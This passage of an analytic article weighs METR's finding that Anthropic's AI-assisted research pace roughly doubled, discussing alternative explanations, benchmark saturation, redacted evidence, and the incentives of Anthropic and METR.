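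A slow starting period could also exaggerate the speed-up, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate might be too high. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2024 and 2025, some of its later progress may have come from catching up, and that source of progress would end once it drew level. OpenAI's internal index has risen only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend for the field, which is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if AI help alone were enough to double the pace, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up more. But Anthropic may instead have better models or use them better, and the public data aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

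The objection that benchmarks overstate ability is harder to apply to METR's result than to a time horizon, because a constant overstatement would affect both periods equally and leave the ratio of 1.9 unchanged. The overstatement would create a false acceleration only if it had grown since October 2025, perhaps because Anthropic trained more heavily on tasks like those in the index. METR does not rule this out, and it does not know how far the acceleration extends to broader and less clearly defined work.

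The estimate could also be too low. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and METR saw signs that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on the German site uncutnews.ch, reproduces METR's list of such concerns, which includes the possibility that recent growth rates are still increasing. The benchmark objection therefore widens the uncertainty around 1.9 but is not a strong reason to choose a much lower number.

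The findings on research judgement partly support both sides. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. Anthropic therefore seems to have sped up substantially while people still made the main decisions. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of judgement would prevent any large acceleration, and it supports the idea that running more experiments can partly make up for choosing them less well.

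A doubling of the pace is compatible with a bottleneck, because Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of two when AI can do only half of the research. If progress became three or four times as fast as before while people still made the main decisions, it would be much harder to argue that judgement sets a fixed limit. METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, but that is a forecast. The acceleration measured so far could reflect either a feedback loop that is gaining speed or a large gain that is reaching its limit.

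### Evidence the public cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but readers have to trust its interpretation of evidence they cannot see. METR also admits that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

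METR's staff saw the material before Anthropic redacted it, so the redactions do not make METR's own judgement worse. But they prevent sceptics from testing whether a different reading of the material would have led to a different number. Outsiders can at least compare the AECI result with public benchmarks, so the problem is most serious for the attribution to AI and the claim about bottlenecks.

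Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned review of how it divides its compute between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. A shift of resources from safety to capabilities could speed up progress without any help from AI, and without the review, this possible alternative cause remains unexamined. There is no public evidence that such a shift happened.

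Both Anthropic and METR have incentives that should be considered when weighing the assessment. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress may attract investors, but evidence that the company has crossed a safety threshold could bring regulation or unwelcome limits, so it is not obvious which finding would suit Anthropic best. METR relies on donations, but it needs companies to keep giving it access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

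METR's prior expectations make its conclusion somewhat more credible. It thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to increase a great deal to double the pace. Greenblatt, another well-informed observer, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi. People who change their minds after seeing private data are more credible than people who already believed the conclusion, though they can still misread the data.

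Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the company still withholds what is driving the speed-up, that analysis could clarify the threshold without letting anyone check how much of the acceleration comes from AI.
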